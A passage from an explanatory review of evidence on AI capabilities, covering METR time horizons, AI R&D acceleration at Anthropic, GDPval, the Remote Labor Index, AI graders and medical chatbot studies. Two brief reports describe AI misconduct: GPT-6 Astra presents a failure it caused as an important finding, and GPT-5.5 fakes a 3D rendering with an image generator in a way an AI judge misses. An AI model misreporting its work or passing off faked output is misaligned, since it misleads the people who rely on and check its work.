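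This makes sense, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole line, and only an error that varies with task length changes its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. Their faster times would make the hardest tasks seem shorter than they are, and progress would look slower than it was.

Another problem is the assumption that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute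 one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

So a steady doubling time does not mean that ability improved steadily. Models that improved at a constant pace would appear to improve faster while their horizons passed through the flat stretch, and slower afterwards. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since 2025, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of over two and over four hours, respectively. Those horizons are well beyond the flat stretch, in a range where each further doubling requires a larger gain in ability. Fithian's estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's simpler curve, so his scale is probably better for comparing progress in different years.

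### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks had become too short to measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published a replacement suite on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, the new suite has more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones.

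*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold each year, compared with about 3.6 times a year at the 196-day doubling time for the whole period.

The 2025 paper extrapolated its trend to predict a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A 40-hour horizon is about two doublings short of that. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach 167 hours in a little over seven months, in mid-2027. The original trend was therefore slower than actual progress on the kind of task METR measures.

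The human times for the new suite are mostly estimates, because paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task would be very expensive. In his note, Kwa had already relayed his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that errors in the estimated length of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration. If the estimates were correct for one-hour tasks but double the true length for week-long ones, an apparent rise from 1 hour to 40 hours (5.3 doublings) would really be a rise to 20 hours (4.3 doublings). The true doubling time would then be 4.4 months instead of 3.6, and progress would still be faster than the long-run trend.

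### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR also added tasks that require judgment and provide no quick feedback, which benchmarks selected for tractability usually exclude. In one, models designed new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the proposals. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Press accounts of the evaluation-design task give somewhat different impressions. Newsroom America says that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal agrees that none was good enough for METR to use, but adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Both accounts can be true if the bar was lower than the standard for actual use. For example, a proposal might be competent but address a question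 that METR had already answered.

Either way, the models do poorly here compared with how they do on clean tasks. A model that can finish a week of programming apparently can't write a page or two of research design that an expert would want to use. However, people rarely have useful ideas for evaluations either, and it would help to know how many proposals from human researchers METR's staff would have accepted. In METR's patch study, maintainers rejected about a third of the patches written by humans.

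The ratings rose from clearly below the bar to borderline above it within a year, which is real improvement on a task that no program can grade. Developers had presumably not trained their models on METR's private opinion of research proposals, so some skill must have carried over from other training. But a few verbal ratings don't give a rate of progress, and nobody can tell whether this improvement is equivalent to one doubling of the time horizon or five. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and the new suite contains only a few of them.

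The results also depend on the choice of tasks. METR picked work relevant to automating AI research, and because designing evaluations is METR's specialty, its staff may judge that work unusually strictly. A teacher planning a lesson or a manager choosing between two suppliers also needs judgment, but often less originality, and models may already do better at such tasks.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

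Two weeks before the update, METR had published evidence that progress on well-specified tasks was speeding up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic gave researchers access to internal data for the assessment, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let them interview staff.

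The public part of the case is based largely on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone using only public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

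In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) found that the data also fit a compromise between a jump and a steady acceleration, with a one-time jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That is still an acceleration and lies within METR's range, so the dispute is about its size. The chart has too few models since October 2025 to settle that.

Readers also cannot check much of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about what it showed as a whole.

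METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speedup of about 1.7 due to AI. In July, Kwa used a rule of thumb to estimate how much Anthropic's extra code sped up its overall progress, and got a similar factor of 1.77. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although both figures come from people at METR and depend on rough assumptions.

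If the guess is right, AI is already very useful in a real and demanding job, which is evidence that its abilities aren't confined to tests. But people at Anthropic still work alongside the models and can supply the judgment the models lack. And because the index consists of benchmarks, a company could double its rate of progress on it by training harder on checkable tasks, even if its models improved at everything else no faster than before.

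### Is there a growing chasm?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. When METR's update appeared ten days later, Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

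METR's results point to a large gap in AI performance between kinds of task, but the evidence on whether it is growing is mixed. Success rates rose in parallel on the messier and cleaner halves of METR's original suite. Visual computer use was far behind programming but was improving at about the same speed. Models also improved noticeably at evaluation design within a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by contrast, found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have deliberately trained their models. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, though it had too little data to be sure. A program can grade WeirdML too, but companies have not recently focused on training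 models for its setup, which gives them no outside tools. So acceleration may depend more on what companies train for than on how easily answers can be checked, though the two overlap.

OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on those in METR's original suite. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons expected from the same models' benchmark scores in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). The table shows his ratios for 80% horizons, the internal figures that Faisal reports, and the expected horizons these imply.

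| Company | 80% horizon on internal tasks | Expected from benchmarks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes (adjusted) | About 9 hours | 33 |
| Google | 9 minutes | About 6 hours | 41 |

These gaps in level are very large, though the comparison probably exaggerates them. METR did not measure the expected horizons, so Naam's comparison uses estimates converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An 80% horizon also depends heavily on how steeply success falls with task length. In real work, a short task may fail because the request was vague or a password was missing, so length predicts success less well and the curve is flatter. For the invented model with a *β* of 0.6, the 80% horizon was a fifth of the 50% horizon. With a *β* of 0.3, it would be about a twenty-fifth. If the first value holds for the benchmark and the second for OpenAI's internal tasks, a ratio of 33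 at the 80% level would correspond to a ratio of only about 7 at the 50% level.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. Faisal says the gap has roughly tripled since June. Some of that increase must come from the projections. OpenAI's internal horizon grew over those four months, so the gap could triple only if the projected horizon more than tripled. That requires a doubling time of under two and a half months, but METR's measurements show one of 3.6 months.

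Changes in what employees ask for could also hold the internal horizon down. As a model improves, people trust it with vaguer and more difficult requests, so a 20-minute task in October may be harder than a 20-minute task in June. A benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks stay the same. The data also cover only four months. Still, OpenAI's employees choose these tasks because they need the work done, so the slow growth is some of the best available evidence that the gap is growing.

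The findings may conflict partly because they cover different periods. The messiness test and the comparison between fields cover models released before the second half of 2025. The signs of a widening gap come mostly from 2026, after progress on checkable tasks had sped up. Performance on checkable tasks and on other tasks may well have improved at similar rates until 2025 and diverged since, if the additional training and research effort went mainly into work that programs can grade.

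Progress on open-ended work could be rapid even if the gap between clean and messy tasks grew quickly. Suppose the horizon on clean tasks doubles every 3.6 months and the horizon on messy tasks every seven. The ratio between them would triple each year, and a chart of clean tasks would increasingly overstate the horizon on messy ones. But the messy horizon would also more than triple each year, growing from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take more than three.

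## Office and freelance work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Most of the evidence so far comes from software development, but most people who work at a computer do something else. In autumn 2025 two groups published tests that cover a wider range of paid work. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best models nearly matched professionals. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard.

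### Tasks written for GDPval

According to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally. It had a language model classify the activities in each occupation, taken from government statistics, as physical or digital. Professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, of which 220 are public. About five people contributed to each task. Reviewers checked, among other things, that each task looked like it would take substantially more than five minutes. The tasks took experts seven hours on average.

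The model receives written instructions, sometimes with reference files, and usually has to produce a Microsoft Office document. In one task it acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to send a quote to a potential client. It gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, but can't ask the client questions. It looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and returns its own spreadsheet.

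An expert compares the model's product with one made by a professional and either picks the better one or declares a tie. In the original study, at least two experts judged each pair. The most informative score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

### Finished projects bought from freelancers

RLI uses past jobs instead of newly written ones. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. Each sample consisted of the brief, any files needed for the job, and the finished product. The freelancers also reported their hours and their price. Reviewers cut 550 projects down to 240, a few of which came from outside Upwork. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost $633, although half had taken 11.5 hours or less. One freelancer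 had spent 60 hours on a 3D model of some earbuds and five animations of their features.

The Remote Labor Index also filters for tractability. It excluded 21 of Upwork's 64 job categories at the start, ruling out physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that judges could not easily inspect in a web browser. It also excluded projects that required contact with other people. The final set covers 23 categories.

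The filter probably lowered scores on RLI. Judges can easily view a video or a floor plan in a browser, so the test is weighted heavily toward multimedia, which Brand and Burnham describe as a general weakness of AI models. The filter also excluded back-end development, the programming behind a website that users don't see, and agents are comparatively good at programming.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading each project with a detailed checklist. This didn't work well for design, where a product could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They switched to holistic review, in which a trained judge compares the AI's product with the freelancer's and decides whether it satisfies the brief equally well, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. Three judges vote on each project.

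Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's public leaderboard, reports that judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the judging is reliable, because the judges failed nearly everything. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Outsiders can't check much of the benchmark, since 230 of the 240 projects are private to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

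### Near parity and near zero

When RLI appeared in October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues described GDPval's early results as near human parity on tasks such as writing, web search and administration. The best agent on RLI, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five and GPT-5 four, so the order of the leaders depended on one or two projects.

By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% on GDPval, with 60% wins and 14% ties. RLI scores were still in single digits and rose sharply only in the summer:

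| Date | Agent | RLI projects done as well as by a professional |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The rise reflects a more generous test setup as well as better models. The first agents had an hour and $30 per project, and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says the agents in the July results had up to 24 hours, at least $50, and a desktop with over 30 professional programs. A second AI agent also criticized each product, and the first kept revising until the critic approved the work or the money ran out. The Center did not test the 2025 models this way, so it is unknown how much of the rise is due to the setup. However, Opus 4.8 had the same help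 as Fable 5 and scored about half as much. Fable 5 had a larger budget ($150), but mainly because it costs more to run.

The June export-control order that cut off access to Fable 5 also interrupted this evaluation. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives an earlier score of 16.1%, based on the 218 projects finished by then. If Fable 5 had failed all of the other 22, it would still have scored 14.6%.

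### Why the numbers were so far apart

The two tests gave very different results even for the same model. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons at a very high effort setting, and completed 2.5% of RLI projects at a medium one.

RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average, but their length doesn't seem to explain why models score so much lower on them. A longer project does give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model met each requirement with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it would complete 73% of tasks with three requirements (0.9³) and 4% of tasks with 30 (0.9³⁰), which are almost the same as the top scores on GDPval and RLI in February. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by how long they had taken people, models did no worse on the longer ones, and if anything slightly better. Transcribing music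 is quick for a skilled person but was still beyond the models, while they could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons therefore don't suit this kind of work, because they depend on longer tasks being harder for AI.

APEX-Agents, a third test in Brand and Burnham's review, is further evidence that task length matters less than it seems to. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and law, and take experts about two hours, but the top score in February was 30%, far below GDPval's. The test's builders had revised the tasks to make them harder for models and had mixed irrelevant files in with the useful ones.

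The type of product seems to matter more. GDPval mostly requires text and Office files, whereas RLI requires videos, music, 3D models and engineering drawings. RLI's agents also worked on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run, so they had to use weaker substitutes. Some made videos with a separate AI model that garbled any text in the picture.

The failures in Scale Labs' analysis of the early agents fit this explanation. Of the failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, and 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. Some projects failed for more than one reason. The few successes were mainly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. GDPval consists mostly of reports and research, so the two tests may agree more closely on similar tasks than their overall scores suggest.

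The instructions explain little of the gap, because both tests give the model everything it needs and nothing more. That is fairly realistic for a freelancer, who often knows nothing about a client beyond the brief, but an office worker has to find the right files, remember company policy and know which colleague to ask. GDPval's scores therefore probably overstate AI's ability in its 44 occupations more than RLI's scores overstate its ability in freelance design. About 5% of GDPval tasks also have a problem with dates. One task is to forecast the energy market in the first half of 2025, but a model with web access can now look up what happened.

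The effect of the grading standard is harder to judge. RLI's standard is whether a client would accept the work, and GDPval's is whether an expert prefers it to a professional's. GDPval's standard can be the stricter one, although it sounds more lenient. If a model's work were always exactly as good as the professional's, RLI's judges should pass all of it, but GDPval's experts would prefer it only half the time, assuming they avoided declaring ties.

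Grading by preference is more lenient when AI work looks good but has a serious flaw. An expert comparing two price quotes might choose the better-written one without noticing that it leaves out the delivery charge, which the client would notice. RLI's judges are told to think like a client. Brand and Burnham could not tell what OpenAI did to stop its experts from judging by appearances. RLI's bar may also be higher because freelancers chose which old projects to sell and may have picked their best.

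### When an AI model does the grading

Expert graders are expensive, and many published GDPval results don't involve any. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA on the 220 public tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro compares the products of two AI models and picks a winner, and the firm turns the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If models *A* and *B* have ratings *R*, then

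$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time. No human work enters the comparison. The ratings can show that one model is better than another, but not whether an employer would accept the work of either. RLI's builders publish Elo ratings too, but theirs include the freelancers' work at a fixed rating of 1,000, so readers can see how far the models fall short.

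Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI designed GDPval for expert reviewers, but people commonly report its results through GDPval-AA. They argue that this makes GDPval much more like an ordinary automatically graded benchmark, even though the tasks are the same.

The Center for AI Safety has tested what happens when an AI judge replaces people on RLI. Its judge opened each product in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept it. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness until its pass rate for four earlier models roughly matched the human one, and then gave it the work of two newer models:

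| Models | Passed by human judges | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, and the Center concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress. That seems too generous, because from the earlier models to Opus 4.8 the pass rate rose by 5 points under human grading and by about 16 under the AI judge. Someone who relied on the AI judge would have had an accurate pass rate for the older models but would then have seen about three times as much progress as there was.

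One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI judge can miss faults. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and made the attractive picture separately with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and agents are still bad at using such software. The new setup may have made the problem worse, because the newer agents revised their work until an AI critic approved it. The remaining faults were therefore more likely to be ones an AI judge would also miss.

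GDPval's documents should be easier for an AI model to check than a 3D bathroom design. According to the Center, OpenAI found that its automatic grader agreed with experts only about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. But a grader can agree with experts fairly well on average and still overrate the newest models, as the RLI judge did.

### Copying a game instead of designing one

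A benchmark builder can also avoid human judges by accepting only tasks that don't need them. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark led from the University of California, Berkeley, and published in June. More than 250 experts helped build it, many by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. It had 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, some of them still awaiting final checks.

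The builders want tasks that represent professional practice, including the software an expert would use. They also want whole jobs rather than single steps, so they would reject "Apply a color filter in DaVinci" (a video editor) but accept moving a running cheetah from one video into another. They require results that a program can check, or at least that can be judged with a clear rubric based on something measurable.

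This last requirement excludes some ordinary work. The builders give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because it has no objectively checkable target. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing role-playing game, mota.exe, in RPGMaker XP, because a grader can make the same moves in the copy and the original and compare the maps, characters and events.

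A client who pays for a new game seldom wants an exact copy of an old one. The accepted task keeps most of the labor of building a game, but leaves out deciding what the game should contain and judging whether anyone would enjoy it. Sun and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks often gave up realism, breadth or verifiability. Their own benchmark also gives up some realism in this example, even though representativeness is one of its three requirements.

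The tasks that passed the filter were still hard. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but below 50% on the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam and under 10% on the hardest. Both benchmarks use programs to check results, but most tasks in Agents' Last Exam require an agent to operate desktop software by sight, which was also a weakness for agents in METR's comparison of fields.

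That may not last. Sun and colleagues argue that a field tends to progress faster once it has a widely used, checkable test, and they hope theirs will have that effect. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement listed the test among the model's computer-use results. If companies train for it, models could become very good at copying games long before they can design one that people want to play.

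### Eleven tasks from one office

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including kinds that are hard to grade (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each model got roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt and no human help.

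Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected every product or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Somebody would have to read the work closely to notice the error, which would take up some of the time the model saved.

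The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that depended on judgment or on learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had plenty of Epoch's charts to imitate but still produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of Epoch's standard in Hong's November test, so even the best current models can't be left to do this office's work alone.

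The test is small, though, and covers an unusual workplace. Epoch also filtered tasks by difficulty, removing a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. The test therefore understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

### How fast the gap is closing

In February 2026 the top scores on GDPval and RLI were 70 points apart. By July the top RLI score had risen to 15.8%, leaving a gap of 58 points if the top GDPval score was still 74%, and more if it had risen. The gap has not closed, though Fable 5 has since had two successors that may score higher.

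At first, scores rose much more slowly on RLI. Between autumn and February it gained less than 2 points, while GDPval gained roughly 24, if "near parity" means that models won or tied about half the comparisons. But a score near zero moves slowly even when a model is improving quickly. The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index allows a fairer comparison, because it ties the odds of success at a score of *p* to capability *C*, difficulty *D* and slope *α*:

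$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{\alpha(C-D)}$$

If two tests have the same slope, a given gain in capability multiplies the odds on both by the same factor, however hard either test is. On GDPval the odds rose from about 1:1 to 2.8:1, a factor of 2.8. On RLI they rose from 1:39 (6 successes to 234 failures) to 1:23, a factor of 1.7. Progress on RLI was still slower by this measure, but by much less than the raw scores suggest. The difference could easily be due to chance, because RLI's rise came from only four more successful projects.

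RLI scores then began to rise faster. From February to July, the odds rose by a factor of 4.3, although some of that came from the better setup. In percentage points, RLI will probably now rise faster than GDPval, which had only 26 points left to gain in February.

The early gap is good evidence that a high score on tidy office documents overstates how much computer work AI can do, but much weaker evidence that AI was improving only at tidy tasks. RLI's projects are too varied for a program to grade reliably, yet the best agent went from completing six of them to about 38 in nine months.

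## Medical questions: AI alone and AI used by patients

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the model a complete brief. People who ask an AI about their health often can't write one, because they don't know which symptoms are relevant. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), so AI's ability to handle incomplete descriptions matters a good deal.

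### What an examination question supplies

MedQA, a popular test of medical knowledge, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. In an invented example, a 20-year-old man has a stiff neck and a severe headache that came on within seconds. The model must choose among a tension headache, a cluster headache, a migraine and a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). A program then checks whether it picked the right option. The pass mark for people is about 60%.

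Whoever wrote that question had already done much of a doctor's work by picking out the facts that matter, including how suddenly the pain began, and narrowing a long list of possible conditions to four. A student who gets this headache at the cinema might type only that his head hurts. He would then have to answer the chatbot's questions, judge several suggested causes and decide whether to go to the hospital.

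Test questions written in a patient's voice can have the same problem. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe a set of such questions in which "patients" give exact durations and count their inhaler uses. Half of the cases include vital signs or laboratory results.

### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people have to supply the facts. The study first appeared in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, and *Nature Medicine* published it in 2026. Andrew Bean also led the survey of 445 benchmarks described earlier.

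Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. One scenario involved a student with a sudden severe headache. Another involved a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath (University of Oxford, 2026). Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

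Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each group gave 600 answers.

The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and asked it the same questions. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up.

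| Model | Model alone, with the full scenario | Model in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

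The gap was smaller for choosing a course of action. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average, while fewer than 44.2% of chatbot users did, about the same as the control group. This choice arguably matters more to a patient, and the models were not very good at it even with all the facts. The scoring for conditions also favored long answers, because naming one relevant condition was enough, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

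### Where the information was lost

Some users did not give the model all the information they had. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seems to have held back facts to test the chatbot.

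The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to get emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even when the chatbot had suggested it. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

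A rough calculation shows how little more medical knowledge would have helped. On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time alone and 68.6% of the time in conversation, which is 72% as often. Participants' final answers included one at most about half as often as the conversations did. If a model had perfect knowledge but its conversations went equally badly, its users would succeed in about

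$$1.00 \times 0.72 \times 0.50 = 36\%$$

of cases, compared with 34% for the real models. This ignores participants who already knew the answer, but it shows why a better exam score might barely change the result. A model that asked better questions and made its best suggestion clearer could help much more without knowing any more medicine.

### Why cheaper tests did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did on the scenarios when using the same models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

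Replacing the participants with an AI model that played the patient did not work much better. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did. They also varied too little, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario did not predict how often people did.

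A simulation in China also overstated how much real people would benefit. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested short lessons on how to talk to a health chatbot that ran on GPT-4o mini. With virtual patients, the lessons raised a score for awareness of one's health needs by 1.25 points. In a randomized trial with 2,113 people, they raised it from 2.34 to 2.95, about half as much. The trial shows that people can get more out of the same model if they know how to use it. Because everyone in the trial used the chatbot, it doesn't show whether the chatbot itself helped.

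Participants in the Oxford study received £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total, and data collection took less than eight weeks. That is cheap compared with the months of expert work behind some coding benchmarks. Benchmark builders usually leave people out because tests with human participants are slow and expensive, but cost alone doesn't explain why such tests are rare. A trial with sick people would cost far more.

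### Exam format can also make models look worse

A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The study's prompts required a one-letter answer and forbade clarifying questions. The 51.6% figure came from four cases, each in 16 versions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of those cases to six other models, using the original prompts, and found an error rate of 17%.

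They also wrote their own asthma case and varied only the form of the answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25. Yet across the original study's 60 cases, free answers scored slightly lower than exam-format answers, at 78.7% against 81.8%. Many of the free answers to the emergency cases depended on the patient checking something and reporting back, which a single-message test can't score.

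An exam can therefore overstate or understate how well a model would advise a patient. Removing the answer options doesn't reliably correct this if there is still no patient to reply to the model.

### Knowledge, performance and benefit

The models in the Oxford study did well at naming conditions when they had the facts, so the study does not prove that exam scores exaggerate what AI knows about medicine, as is sometimes claimed. The exam scores did overstate the benefit to users, which depends on what people would have done otherwise. The models alone succeeded about 95% of the time, people using them about 33%, and people without them about 47%. Using the models therefore lowered people's success rate by about 14 percentage points, even though the models' knowledge was nearly perfect by this measure. A model that knew less could still be a great help to someone with no internet access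 and no doctor nearby. The trials of software developers also measured the benefit to users, and it too could be negative despite high benchmark scores.

A reasonable reply is that medical ability includes more than knowledge. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. If someone passed every exam but never asked the right questions, we would not call them a good doctor. So an exam score does overstate AI's ability if "ability" means being able to do a doctor's job.

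Newer systems seem to be better at interviewing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic in 2025. AMIE asked each patient about their symptoms in a text chat up to five days before an appointment, then listed possible diagnoses. In 90% of cases, the list included the diagnosis in the patient's records eight weeks later. Evaluators who did not know which plans came from the AI rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', although the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective.

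This suggests that a model can get the facts it needs from a patient if its developers design it to ask. However, the doctors saw AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the final diagnosis. The cases were also easier than average, since the clinic excluded emergencies, mental health problems and people with more than one main complaint. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether patients were better off. Patients also didn't have to act on AMIE's suggestions alone, which is where many of the Oxford participants went wrong.

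### Clinicians with AI

Clinicians should find it easier than patients to describe a case and judge the answer. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those who used a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who did not. The Oxford result therefore does not hold for everyone who uses AI.

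Experienced doctors have benefited less consistently from AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials. In the 2024 trial, GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. In the 2025 trial, it improved their decisions about patient care but made them slower. In the 2026 trial, AI improved their diagnoses. None of the trials showed that physicians with AI did better than AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a broader meta-analysis with a similar result. Across 106 experiments, people with AI generally did better than people without it, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people.

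Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI in routine care. Its tool, AI Consult, reads what a clinician enters in a patient's record and automatically gives feedback. An early study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found from reviews of patient records that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

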